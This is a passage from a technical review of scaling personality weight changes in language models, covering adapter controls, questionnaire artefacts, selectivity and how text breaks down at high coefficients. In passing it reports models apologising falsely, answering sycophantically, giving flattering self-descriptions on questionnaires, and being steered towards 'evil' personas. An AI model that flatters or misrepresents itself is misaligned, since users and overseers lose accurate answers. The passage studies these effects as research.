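At α = 1 the answer is still advice, but with less substance. At α = 1.5 the response no longer addresses the question. The speaker says "I dislike being disturbed" and then rephrases nearly the same point until the text ends with a wish not to be vexed. At α = 2 there is hardly any answer left.

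It's hard to separate the trait from the damage in the last two answers. They could reflect successful suppression of conscientiousness, since a careless, comfort-loving person might well ignore the question and talk about their own comfort, or shrug it off in four words. But the complaint goes round in circles, and the final reply lacks even a capital letter. The judge might not flag that reply under its rules, because a four-word fragment has no loops or unrelated sentences. A separate score for whether the answer helps with the question would detect the problem.

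The change is also uneven. The answer's length falls, rises again and then collapses, so the answers at α = 0 and 1 would not be enough to predict the one at 1.5. This result comes from one question to talkie, an unusually fragile model that gives strange answers even at α = 0. When asked how to stay calm with a deadline the next day, it recommended "thinking calmly and seriously of death". A modern model should stay coherent at higher values of α.

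### An adapter trained to change nothing

The team trained the control adapter in the same way as the others, but with a constitution that instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits. The control still changed the models' behaviour, so an adapter learns something besides its trait. It affected Gemma's frustration, and on Llama it changed the rate of false apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. A false apology is one the model makes after a user objects to a correct answer.

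Baines and colleagues offer two explanations. Instructing a model to hold its traits steady may itself change how it answers, or some other part of the procedure may be responsible. In either case, these deltas contain more than the trait, as Sun and colleagues' did, and α multiplies both parts:

δ = t + p  so that  θ(α) = θ_start + αt + αp

where t is the trait part and p is what the training procedure adds whichever trait it teaches. In an invented example, the starting model apologises falsely 20% of the time, the control adapter raises this to 45%, and the agreeableness amplifier raises it to 50%. Compared with the starting model, agreeableness seems to add 30 points. Compared with the control, it adds 5. If the team then doubled α and false apologies rose again, most of that rise could come from p, and a smooth curve would be poor evidence that the trait works as a dial.

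The right baseline for an adapter at α = 1.5 is therefore the control adapter at α = 1.5, and a full response curve needs a matching curve for the control. This comparison is still imperfect because the model also learns something from the control's own constitution.

*Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), a write-up from the unreviewed replication, describes what p might contain. With 134 trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, the second training stage added one direction that all of them share, which turned advice to the user into first-person speech in character. This direction accounts for 15% of each adapter's squared length (about 39% of its length). The talkie answers show this kind of switch between α = 1 and α = 1.5, so the complaint may come as much from the self-reflection training as from low conscientiousness. The second stage contributes about half of the squared length, according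 to *Personality in weight space*. It adds little that distinguishes one trait from another, but the adapters that include it generally move the judge's trait scores further.

Much of a delta can also be specific to a single run. The model card for persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* compares four small adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on identical data with different random seeds. Their lengths agree to within 0.6%, so α = 1 means about the same distance in each run. But their directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.03 between them and adapters for low neuroticism.

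These two figures allow a rough estimate. If each adapter consists of p, plus or minus t, and a random part unrelated to anything else, then as shares of the squared length

p² + t² = 0.12  and  p² − t² = 0.03

which gives 7.5% for the shared part, 4.5% for the trait and 88% for the random part. The random part need not be idle. Each low-rank adapter starts from its own random matrix A and can reach the same behaviour by a different route through the weights, so two runs may do the same job with changes that barely overlap. These early adapters have rank 4 and come from a different recipe than the main ones, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over. They do show how small the measurable trait part can be in a delta whose length is almost perfectly reproducible.

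Baines and colleagues tried something close to removing p and scaling only t. They treated the starting model and the ten Llama adapters as eleven points in weight space and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points differ most. The last of the ten components cleanly separated the starting model from all ten adapters, so it seemed to capture the effect of the procedure. The separation alone is weak evidence, because with eleven points in ten dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate one point from the rest. When the team shifted the adapters along this component to improve them, the trait disappeared.

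Subtraction is a more promising way to cancel p. If the amplifier is p + t and the suppressor is p − t, half of their difference is t. The replication tried a version of this by averaging the adapters for adjectives at the high end of each trait and subtracting the average for the low end. In *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, adding the resulting extraversion direction at α = 2 closed 50% of the gap between the starting score and the maximum, and moved the other four traits by 7 or 8% on average. The single extraversion amplifier closed 64% of the gap but moved the other traits by 28%. Subtraction may not explain all of the improvement, because averaging over many adapters also cancels some of the random part. Each figure also comes from only 24 questions put to one small model.

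## Whether questionnaires and observed behaviour agree

Most of the response curves so far depend at least partly on the model's answers about its own character. Sun and colleagues interviewed their models, Chen and Pan used a questionnaire, and Baines and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions for most of their six models. A smooth curve on such a test implies a smooth change in behaviour only if the answers and behaviour change together. In recent experiments, persona prompts changed questionnaire scores but hardly affected behaviour, while adapters changed a model's writing with little effect on its questionnaire scores.

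### Self-reports compared with behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control, then tested them on five tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking by how many of 32 cards the model chose to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. The sycophancy task recorded whether the model switched sides on a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Every model took each test 27 times, under three system prompts and three levels of randomness.

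Models' higher trait scores on questionnaires did not reliably go with the behaviour that human research links to those traits. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models tended to do better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

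This first result is weaker than it looks because the analysis compares repeated runs of the same model. These runs differ little in personality, so there is little variation in the trait that behaviour could correlate with.

A second experiment avoids the problem by changing the trait on purpose. Han and colleagues added a prompt describing an agreeable persona and tested how well different scores could distinguish these runs from ordinary ones. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (regression coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control scored higher on the self-control questionnaire but did not reliably take fewer risks.

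A weight change trained on examples of behaviour may affect behaviour more than these prompts did. The choice of task also matters, because agreeableness needn't make a model change its mind about a moral dilemma. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that shaping a model towards low conscientiousness worsened its results on tests of truthfulness, sycophancy and general knowledge. Baines and colleagues' neuroticism adapters changed how much frustration Gemma expressed in long conversations. So a trait intervention can change behaviour, but a questionnaire score doesn't show which behaviour will change or by how much.

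### How agreement imitates a trait

Part of the problem is how models use rating scales. Acquiescence bias is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in human surveys. Questionnaires guard against it by mixing forward and reverse items. Agreeing with a forward item, such as "I worry about things", raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with a reverse item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it.

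Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used these two kinds of item to separate the trait from the bias. Let F be the average rating on a trait's forward items and R the average on its reverse items, before any reversal of scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral,

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2  and  bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

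A more anxious respondent has a higher F and a lower R, which raises the trait estimate. If a respondent just agrees more, F and R both rise, which raises only the bias estimate.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 chat models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with statements describing neuroticism, such as those about worrying, tended to agree less with statements describing its opposite, such as those about staying calm (correlation −0.82). Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other. This bias toward agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait, and for 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items.

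These percentages describe differences between unmodified models. They show that the bias can be large enough to distort a response curve, but not that a personality delta mostly changes the bias.

Suppose that raising α only makes the model agree more, which adds d to its rating of every item. On a scale with f forward and r reverse items, the trait score then rises by

d(f − r)/(f + r)

The 44-item Big Five Inventory has more forward than reverse items for every trait. The table shows how much each trait score appears to change when every rating rises by half a point.

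| Trait | Forward items | Reverse items | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8 | 2 | +0.30 |
| Extraversion | 5 | 3 | +0.13 |
| Neuroticism | 5 | 3 | +0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 4 | +0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 4 | +0.06 |

If the model's tendency to agree with questionnaire items grows linearly with α, the openness curve will be straight even though the model is no more curious than before. The same artefact can also bend the curve, because once the forward-scored items reach 5, further agreement can only raise the ratings of the reverse-scored items, which lowers the trait score. Someone could easily mistake that rise and fall for a trait that strengthens until the model's text breaks down.

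The bias can also favour disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Braun, with 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned towards "No" in English. The paper's own results show some models leaning strongly towards "Yes" and others towards "No". A preference for the first or second option has the same effect in a test with two choices, so the Myers-Briggs scores on Qwen3-14B could also be affected if the questionnaire doesn't balance the order of its options. Behavioural tasks don't solve the problem by themselves, because Meyer and colleagues found a similar bias in gambling tasks, where a model may seem to like risk because it prefers whichever option is labelled B.

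Even when the items are balanced, a model may distort its score by choosing the most flattering answers. It would then agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude, which looks the same as high agreeableness. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) measured this in nine models by comparing their answers when told to be honest with their answers when told to make a good impression. The difference was large on agreement scales and much smaller when the models had to choose between two equally flattering statements.

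### Questionnaires and writing across 100 adapters

The unreviewed project that retrained the Big Five adapters on Qwen3.5-4B directly compared the model's questionnaire answers with its writing. The project's pages name no author, but they include a draft post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), and the adapters are on Hugging Face under the account EternalRecursion. The results show how far the two measures can diverge, although one small model and one training recipe can't support a general conclusion.

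The project trained 134 adapters, each on a single adjective such as "creative" or "unkind". One hundred of the adjectives are standard markers of the Big Five, with twenty for each trait. Each of these 100 adapters took the Big Five Inventory and also answered 24 open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on each trait without knowing which adapter had produced them. Personality in weight space's *Behaviour* gives the correlations between the two sets of scores:

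| Questionnaire scale | Correlation with the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.32 |
| Openness | 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | −0.15 |
| Neuroticism | −0.23 |

The negative figure for neuroticism is expected, because the judge scored its opposite, emotional stability. The figures for openness and agreeableness are too small to distinguish from zero. Even for extraversion, the questionnaire accounts for only 16% of the variation in the judge's scores.

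An unreliable judge would weaken the correlations, but not by enough to explain why they are so low. When the judge rescored a sample of answers from Persona Cartography's ten Big Five factor adapters, its two sets of extraversion scores correlated at 0.73. Correcting for that much noise would raise the correlation between questionnaire and observed extraversion from 0.40 to about 0.47.

The ten adapters for disagreeable adjectives produced much less agreeable answers than the ten for agreeable adjectives, but their self-descriptions on the questionnaire were about equally agreeable. The judge's agreeableness scores, as calculated from the shifts in *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, averaged about 3.6 out of 7 for the disagreeable adapters and about 5.9 for the agreeable ones. On the questionnaire, scored from 0 to 1, the disagreeable adapters averaged 0.94 and the agreeable ones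 0.92.

The starting model's tendency to agree probably contributes. Its average rating is 4.64 on forward items and 2.88 on reverse items. Meyer and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.76 points towards agreement, but this estimate is rough because it pools five different traits. Across the adapters, the average rating before reverse-scoring has a correlation of 0.72 with the neuroticism score. The two measures overlap because the average includes the neuroticism items, but these are only 8 of the 44 items.

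TRAIT, the test that Baines and colleagues used on all six models, did better. Lee, Lim and colleagues built it from multiple-choice questions about realistic situations (*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*), so the model chooses a response instead of rating a description of itself. On Qwen3.5-4B it correctly separated the high and low adapters on all five traits. That makes Baines and colleagues' curves more credible than if they had used agreement ratings. But the project's best reported correlation for TRAIT, 0.82 for agreeableness, is with the adapters' positions in weight space, so it doesn't show that the test predicts the model's writing.

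In this project, the second training stage, which teaches self-description, moved questionnaire scores an average of 0.019 further in the trained direction. The effect is real but small, at least on this questionnaire.

All these comparisons use whole adapters, so they don't show how questionnaire scores and writing change as α rises for a single adapter. For some traits, the scores and the trait's expression in writing might still rise together, but the agreeableness result means one would have to check this for each trait before using a questionnaire to choose α.

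### Selectivity

The project also scaled weight changes and judged the resulting text. It used factor analysis, which finds a few patterns behind many correlated measurements, to find five directions that summarise how the adapters differ. It then added each direction to the starting model at several coefficients. *Selectivity* is the change in the judged trait that changes most, divided by the average change in the other four. A value near 1 means the direction changes all five traits about equally.

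| Direction | Trait that moves most | Change per unit of α | Selectivity | Change at α = −2 | Change at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.91 | 10.13 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 1.02 | 2.76 | −3.5 | +0.7 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.48 | 1.08 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.50 | 4.44 | −0.6 | +1.5 |
| Imagination | Openness | 0.81 | 4.19 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

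The arousal and fearful withdrawal directions move their main traits at almost the same rate, so a test of the target trait alone would rate them as equally good. But fearful withdrawal moves the other four traits by an average of 0.44 points per unit of α, compared with 0.11 for arousal. (Despite its name, the fearful withdrawal direction makes the model bolder at positive α.)

The change per unit of α is an average over positive and negative values of α, whose effects can differ greatly in size. Subtracting the competence direction lowers conscientiousness by about 1.75 points per unit, while adding it raises conscientiousness by only 0.35. The starting model already scores high on conscientiousness, so there is little room for the score to rise.

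The table's description suggests that selectivity compares slopes, in which case a high value can also hide side effects. For example, the project tested a separate agreeableness direction, made by subtracting the average disagreeable adapter from the average agreeable one. Adding this direction lowered conscientiousness by about 0.9 points at α = 2 and by about 1.3 points at α = −2. Because it fell at both ends, a straight line through the results has a slope of only 0.1 points per unit, which would suggest hardly any effect. When each end is measured separately, agreeableness moved only 3.8 and 2.7 times as far as the other traits did on average. The warmth direction's selectivity of 10.13 could be too high for the same reason, although that direction was not the one tested here.

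### A unit that was wrong by a factor of two

In this project, α = 2 equals the size of one adapter, although the draft post still describes α in units of one adapter's length. The project scaled each direction to a reference length of 0.81 before multiplying it by α, on the assumption that α = 1 matched one adapter. A later audit, described in Personality in weight space's *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, found that the reference length omitted the adapter software's scaling factor, lora_alpha/r, which here is 128/64 = 2. One adapter is therefore twice as long as the project had assumed.

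The mistake changes the labels on the horizontal axis but not the shape of the curves or the selectivity. A change the size of a full adapter along the warmth direction moves agreeableness by about 1.8 points instead of 0.9. After the correction, the table covers only weight changes no larger than the ones training produced, so it can't show whether the traits would keep strengthening beyond that size.

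It also makes the signs of damage more worrying. In another experiment, the project tested 72 directions spread evenly over part of the weight space at α = 1.5, or three quarters of an adapter's length. According to *Behaviour and interventions*, 48 of them produced no repetition loops on any prompt, so the other 24 produced at least one. These directions mix traits in ways that nobody trained, so a single personality delta may be safer at the same length.

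### What a sound sweep measures

A sweep of α needs scores at every coefficient for at least the target trait, the other traits, and coherence. All three scores should come from the same free text, written in response to ordinary requests.

The judge should score the texts in random order without knowing α, because expecting a stronger trait at higher coefficients could bias the scores. The answers should also be complete. In the Qwen3.5-4B project, about 59% of answers in the main set of texts were cut off mid-sentence at the 512-token limit, so they could not show any loop or contradiction that would have started later.

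If a researcher drops incoherent answers, the trait average at high α covers only the prompts that the model could still handle, so the results look better than they are. Keeping those answers can lower the average. Reporting the share of incoherent answers beside the trait average makes both problems visible.

With 24 prompts, small changes are hard to detect. If the change from the starting model varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The 0.2-point rise in emotional stability at α = 2 could then easily be due to chance.

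A questionnaire can still be a useful extra check if it has equal numbers of forward and reverse items for each trait. Calculating the trait score and the model's tendency to agree with items separately at every α would then show how much of the curve comes from that tendency.

Repeating the α = 0 condition in every run also helps. Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before answering unless the user turns this off, and the project had to discard three sets of results because reasoning had been left on by mistake. For the later Big Five adapters, the project regenerated the starting model's 24 answers and confirmed that they matched the earlier ones exactly. A mismatch would have shown that something other than the weight change was affecting the results.

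## Why expression rises smoothly and why the text then breaks down

Most of the response curves so far have roughly the same shape: the trait strengthens steadily as α rises, then levels off, and at a high enough α the text breaks down. The rise and the levelling off follow largely from how a language model selects words. The breakdown has several possible causes, and the evidence for them comes mostly from interventions closely related to the personality delta, because few of the personality experiments measured coherence at every coefficient.

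### The log-odds of a single choice

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one. Suppose it is describing its weekend and could go on with "I called some friends" or "I stayed in with a book". The log-odds L of the outgoing continuation are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the quiet one. They depend smoothly on the weights, so near the starting model

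L(α) ≈ L(0) + gα + ½cα²

Here g is the dot product of δ with the gradient of L at the starting weights, and c is the curvature of L along δ. The value of g measures how strongly the weight change favours the outgoing continuation. While α is small, the last term is tiny, so equal steps in α add nearly equal amounts to the log-odds. Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so we can't conclude from the formula alone that the straight part reaches α = 1. That has to be measured, and Xu and colleagues found a linear region at small coefficients.

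The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

If the log-odds of choosing an outgoing continuation are −2 + 4α, its probability is 0.12 in the starting model (α = 0), 0.50 at α = 0.5, 0.88 at α = 1, 0.98 at α = 1.5 and 0.998 at α = 2. Each 0.5 increase in α raises the log-odds by 2, but the probability rises by 38 percentage points in each of the first two steps, 10 in the third and less than 2 in the fourth.

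Other choices in the same text start from different probabilities. The table adds one choice that the starting model would almost never make and one that it already favours, both with the same slope of 4.

| α | Log-odds start at −6 | Log-odds start at −2 | Log-odds start at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
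| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The average rises by 21, 17, 16 and 13 points, which is close to a straight line, although none of the three curves is straight. A judge who scores a whole answer does something like this averaging over hundreds of choices and dozens of prompts. The trait score can therefore rise smoothly and almost linearly even if individual choices don't, as long as different choices switch at different coefficients.

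The columns also suggest why scaling can increase some traits only a little. For a model that is already agreeable, most choices fall in the right-hand column, where α = 0.5 achieves nearly all of the possible gain. A delta for behavior the model rarely shows starts from the left-hand column, where there is almost no gain until α = 1 and the largest gains come from extrapolation.

### When the behaviour levels off and when the score does

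In the example, the choice between calling friends and staying in has saturated by α = 1.5. The model already picks the outgoing option 98% of the time, so a higher coefficient can hardly change that. This is different from a score that stops changing because it has reached the end of the rating scale. On Llama, eight of Sun and colleagues' ten deltas must reach that limit if their linear trends continue.

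The two can happen together. Suppose the model could also write "I threw a party for sixty people", and that this continuation starts at −6. At α = 1.5, the probability of the mild choice has leveled off while that of the extreme one is rising fastest. The text keeps changing, but the score stays flat if the judge gives both kinds of answer 5 out of 5. This would fit the low-agreeableness model, which moved from selfishness to threats while its score had almost no room left to fall.

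One could distinguish the two cases by preparing several pairs of answers, from mildly to extremely outgoing, and computing the log-odds of each pair at every α. If the probability of the outgoing answer is near 1 even for the extreme pairs, the behaviour has reached its limit, at least among the answers tested. If that probability is still rising while the judge's score is flat, the judge's scale doesn't extend far enough to measure the increase.

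Neither explanation covers a third kind of flattening. Xu and colleagues measured log-odds directly and still found a region where the response converged. Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so something inside the network must be weakening the effect of each further step. Normalisation, discussed below, is a good candidate.

### A weight change that acts like a constant push

At each token, every layer hands the next one a list of numbers called the hidden state. Activation steering controls a trait by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to this list. Scaling a weight change looks like a different operation, because what an adapter adds depends on its input. For one weight matrix with input z, a scaled adapter adds α(BA)z. Let μ be the average of z over many prompts. Then

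α(BA)z = α(BA)μ + α(BA)(z − μ)

The first term on the right is the same vector for every prompt, multiplied by α, so it is a steering vector. The second term varies with the prompt. If the first term accounts for most of the effect, scaling the adapter amounts to adjusting the strength of a steering vector.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this on 18 models from seven families. They trained rank-8 adapters for four "traits": answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, and in bullet points. The training answers came from the same model under a system prompt that asked for the trait. They then replaced everything the adapter added at each matrix with the constant term. On average the adapters kept 88% of their gain over the starting model. When the researchers did the opposite and removed the constant term, 33% of the gain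 remained. (The two figures needn't add up to 100%, because the layers above respond nonlinearly.)

Half of these traits are more like formats than characters, and none belongs to the Big Five. Gröger and colleagues also trained "shift adapters", which only add one fixed vector per layer, at every position and whatever the input. These produced 75 behaviours in all 14 instruction-tuned models they tried, including some closer to personality, such as sycophantic, passive-aggressive and melancholic answers. Adding a constant vector can evidently produce something like a temperament, but this doesn't show that an ordinary adapter for melancholy works mainly through its constant part.

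The resemblance is also weaker for weight changes with no rank limit. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices in full, the constant part alone kept 69% of the gain on the four traits, compared with 87% for low-rank adapters. Sun and colleagues' deltas also have no rank limit, so more of their effect may vary with the prompt.

Adapters also differ from steering vectors in when they act. In a test on six behaviours and tasks, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was active only while the model read the prompt, but only 12% when it was active only while the model wrote the answer. Steering experiments often add their vector while the model writes. In some of the pirate runs, the model took on the persona in its first words or not at all. If personality deltas behave this way, single answers will vary a lot at intermediate coefficients even when the average moves smoothly, as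 they did in Jin and colleagues' tests.

Adding the same vector to a hidden state can have different effects on different prompts. Gröger and colleagues derive the first-order effect of adding αb to a hidden state h as α times the Jacobian of the later layers at h (the matrix of their sensitivities to small changes) multiplied by b. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so the slope g in the log-odds formula does too. A coefficient that makes a model chatty when asked about its weekend may barely change its answer to a tax question, even if the weight change itself doesn't distinguish between the two prompts.

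### What happens when the push is scaled

Gröger and colleagues also scaled trained shift adapters for the four traits. Their adherence score measures how much closer the adapted model's answers are to the reference answers than the starting model's are. They used a program to check the format for bullet points and counted overlapping words for the other three traits. The last column gives the distance between the adapted model's hidden states and the starting model's, where 1 is the usual distance among the starting model's own states.

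| Strength of the push | Adherence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 1.79 |
| 4 | −0.011 | 2.34 |

The adapters worked over a much narrower range of strengths than was reported for the personality experiments. At half strength they had less than a fifth of their full effect, and at double strength they had lost two thirds of it. On a finer grid, the typical run kept at least half of its gain only between 0.70 and 1.66 times the trained strength.

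The rise in expression fits the log-odds model well. A choice with log-odds of −5 + 7α has probabilities of 0.04, 0.18 and 0.88 at the first three strengths, while the measured scores are 3%, 18% and 100% of the score at full strength. A model that hardly ever answers as a pirate starts near the bottom of the logistic curve, so expression changes little at first and then rises quickly. Extraversion and conscientiousness start nearer the middle in most chat models and should respond more gradually.

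The decline above the trained strength is harder to interpret, because two features of the experiment favor a peak at that strength. Gröger and colleagues chose each adapter's learning rate to give the highest adherence there, so changing the strength in either direction would tend to lower adherence. The word-overlap score also compares each answer with one particular pirate's answer, so a model that became a more extravagant pirate would score lower.

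Some of the fall is probably real damage. At double strength, the pirate and grumpy-critic adapters scored lower than the unadapted model. Their answers shared fewer words with the in-character answers than a plain answer does, which suggests that they had lost the subject as well as the intended style. The bullet-point adapter, whose score doesn't depend on particular words, kept 58% of its gain. In another test, using twelve kinds of instruction that a program can check, half the gain had disappeared by 1.27 times the trained strength. That loss may not all be damage, because such instructions can include word limits and bans on commas, and a word limit, unlike extraversion, specifies a correct amount.

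The range was wider for changes of direction than for changes of strength. When Gröger and colleagues mixed in a random vector at right angles to the trained one, adherence depended mainly on the size of the part along the trained direction. The random part reduced adherence comparatively little, even at twice the length of the trained vector. Turning the vector towards a different trait halved adherence at an angle of 26 degrees, compared with 44 degrees for a random direction. So the parts of a personality delta that differ randomly between training runs may be fairly harmless at high α, while the parts that carry meaning, such as a shared dialogue style, may do more harm. This extrapolates from vectors to weights, and none of these experiments tested it on a personality delta.

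### Trait and coherence under activation steering

If a scaled delta acts partly like a steering vector, the closest available evidence on breakdown comes from steering experiments that score both trait and coherence. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and "loser", meaning chronically helpless.

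For each persona, the researchers wrote five system prompts designed to elicit it and five neutral ones, and recorded the model's hidden states while it answered twenty questions under each. They averaged the hidden states for each set of prompts and used the difference as the steering vector. They then added or subtracted multiples of this vector while the model answered twenty new questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence, and the researchers averaged the scores over five runs of 200 answers.

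Coherence fell whether the vector amplified or suppressed a persona, but it fell sooner and more steeply with amplification. Izawa and colleagues explain that amplifying evil moves the model towards text it almost never writes, while suppressing evil moves it towards its usual text. If the same holds for weights, the largest usable α would differ between the two ends of a trait. For a chat model that starts out agreeable and organised, text should break down at a smaller α with the deltas for low agreeableness and low conscientiousness than with those for the high ends.

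Standard benchmarks largely failed to detect the collapse. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucinating, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, had no clear relation to coherence. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell, but only at larger strengths.

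The MMLU results are therefore weak evidence that larger models stay coherent at large coefficients. Sun and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores are better evidence because a judge reads the models' answers, but instruction following also failed later than coherence in the steering experiment.

Izawa and colleagues also found that how strongly a model can express a trait before coherence suffers depends on where the vector is added. It is usually added to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They suspected that this amplifies a lot of unrelated content, so they looked for the parts of the network where personas arise. In each model, they found three attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) in a single layer that contributed strongly to every persona. Switching off these heads made the personas much weaker but left coherence and MMLU scores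 stable.

The measure for comparing locations was the average trait score attainable while coherence stays at 80 or above. For the humorous persona on Qwen, pushing on the residual stream after a full layer gave 17.8, and pushing only on the three heads gave 60.7. Pushing on the heads did best in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. All three exceptions on Llama involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination.

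A personality delta usually changes every layer at once, so an adapter confined to a few well-chosen heads might have a wider usable range. However, a trained weight change may not respond the same way as a vector extracted from prompts. Gröger and colleagues found that their trained vectors had an average adherence of 0.45 on the four traits, compared with 0.20 for the best extracted vector.

For the Big Five, *The Steerable Self* reports that adding such a difference vector gave the most consistent dose-response in small Llama models, towards both the high and low ends of the traits. Judge scores rose by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with a trained classifier's direction and removing a direction from the hidden state produced no reliable change in behaviour, even though both methods peaked at the same layers. Finding where a trait is readable therefore doesn't guarantee a dose-response.

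### Trait words in the wrong places

The log-odds model can also explain why the text seems fine as α increases, then quickly falls apart. Pushing the model towards enthusiasm makes words like "wonderful" more likely where they fit and, to some extent, where they don't. Suppose that in the middle of a plain clause, "wonderful" starts with log-odds of −12 relative to the word that belongs there, and the push raises them by 4 per unit of α, as before.

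| α | Chance of a misplaced word at each position | Expected number in 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 400 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 in 56 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 36 |

The log-odds rise by the same amount for each equal increase in α. The reader sees nothing wrong at α = 1, an odd word in some answers at 1.5, and nonsense at 2.5. The word choices that suit the trait saturate well before the text becomes nonsense, and the usable range of α lies between those two points. Real text would deteriorate faster, because each misplaced word becomes part of the context for the next one and can start a repetition loop. The restaurant review in Xu and colleagues' paper, which contains "food food wonderful", looks like this kind of failure.

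An MMLU question gives the same push only one letter to spoil, which may be why those scores hold up.

### How changes accumulate across layers

So far the push has acted on the final choice of word directly. In a real model it passes through the remaining layers first, and with a personality delta each of those layers has changed too. For two adapted layers, leaving out everything nonlinear, the combined effect is

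(1 + αa)(1 + αb) = 1 + α(a + b) + α²ab

The last term appears because the second layer works on input that the first layer has already altered. It is small at α = 1 if a and b are small, and it quadruples when α doubles.

A model like Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If each layer enlarged the trait-related part of the hidden state by 2% at α = 1, 4% at α = 2 and 6% at α = 3, that part would grow across all 32 layers by factors of 1.02³² = 1.9, 1.04³² = 3.5 and 1.06³² = 6.5. A single layer that produced the same factor of 1.9 at α = 1 would produce only 2.8 at α = 2 and 3.7 at α = 3.

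Normalisation layers weaken this effect. They sit at the entrance to each part of a layer and divide the hidden state by its own overall size. If every number in the hidden state grew 6.5 times, normalisation would cancel the growth completely. It can't cancel a change in proportions, though. Suppose that a push at right angles to the original hidden state is half as long as it. After normalisation to a length of 1, the two parts have these sizes:

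| α | Size of the push | Size of the original content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Each increase in α strengthens the push by less, which could be why Xu and colleagues' log-odds level off. Meanwhile the original content shrinks, including the question, the grammar of the sentence so far and whatever the model was about to say. The leveling off and the breakdown would then have the same cause. At α = 4 the later layers receive twice as much trait as context, a mixture they were not trained on.

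The distances Gröger and colleagues measured are some evidence that hidden states leave their normal range. They rose from 1.47 at the trained strength to 2.34 at four times that strength, while adherence fell to nothing. A random push of the same length as the trained one left the distance at 0.98, so length alone doesn't move the states out of range. The network seems to damp directions it doesn't use and carry the trained one forward. But the behaviour was strongest at a distance of 1.47, which is already well outside the starting model's usual states, so leaving that range can't be harmful in itself. It isn't clear where the harm begins.

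### Six adapted layers compared with one

*LARA* (Ekin, Choi and Jie, 2026) directly compares changing many layers with changing one. Each of its modules reads the hidden state at a chosen layer, normalises it, passes it through two small matrices and adds the result back to the residual stream. The model's weights don't change, so the modules are not weight deltas. They are not personality adapters either. The researchers trained them on mostly Python code, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

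After training, they multiplied the modules' output by a number that works like α and measured perplexity on similar text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text. A value of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

| Multiplier | Six adapted layers | One adapted layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
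| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

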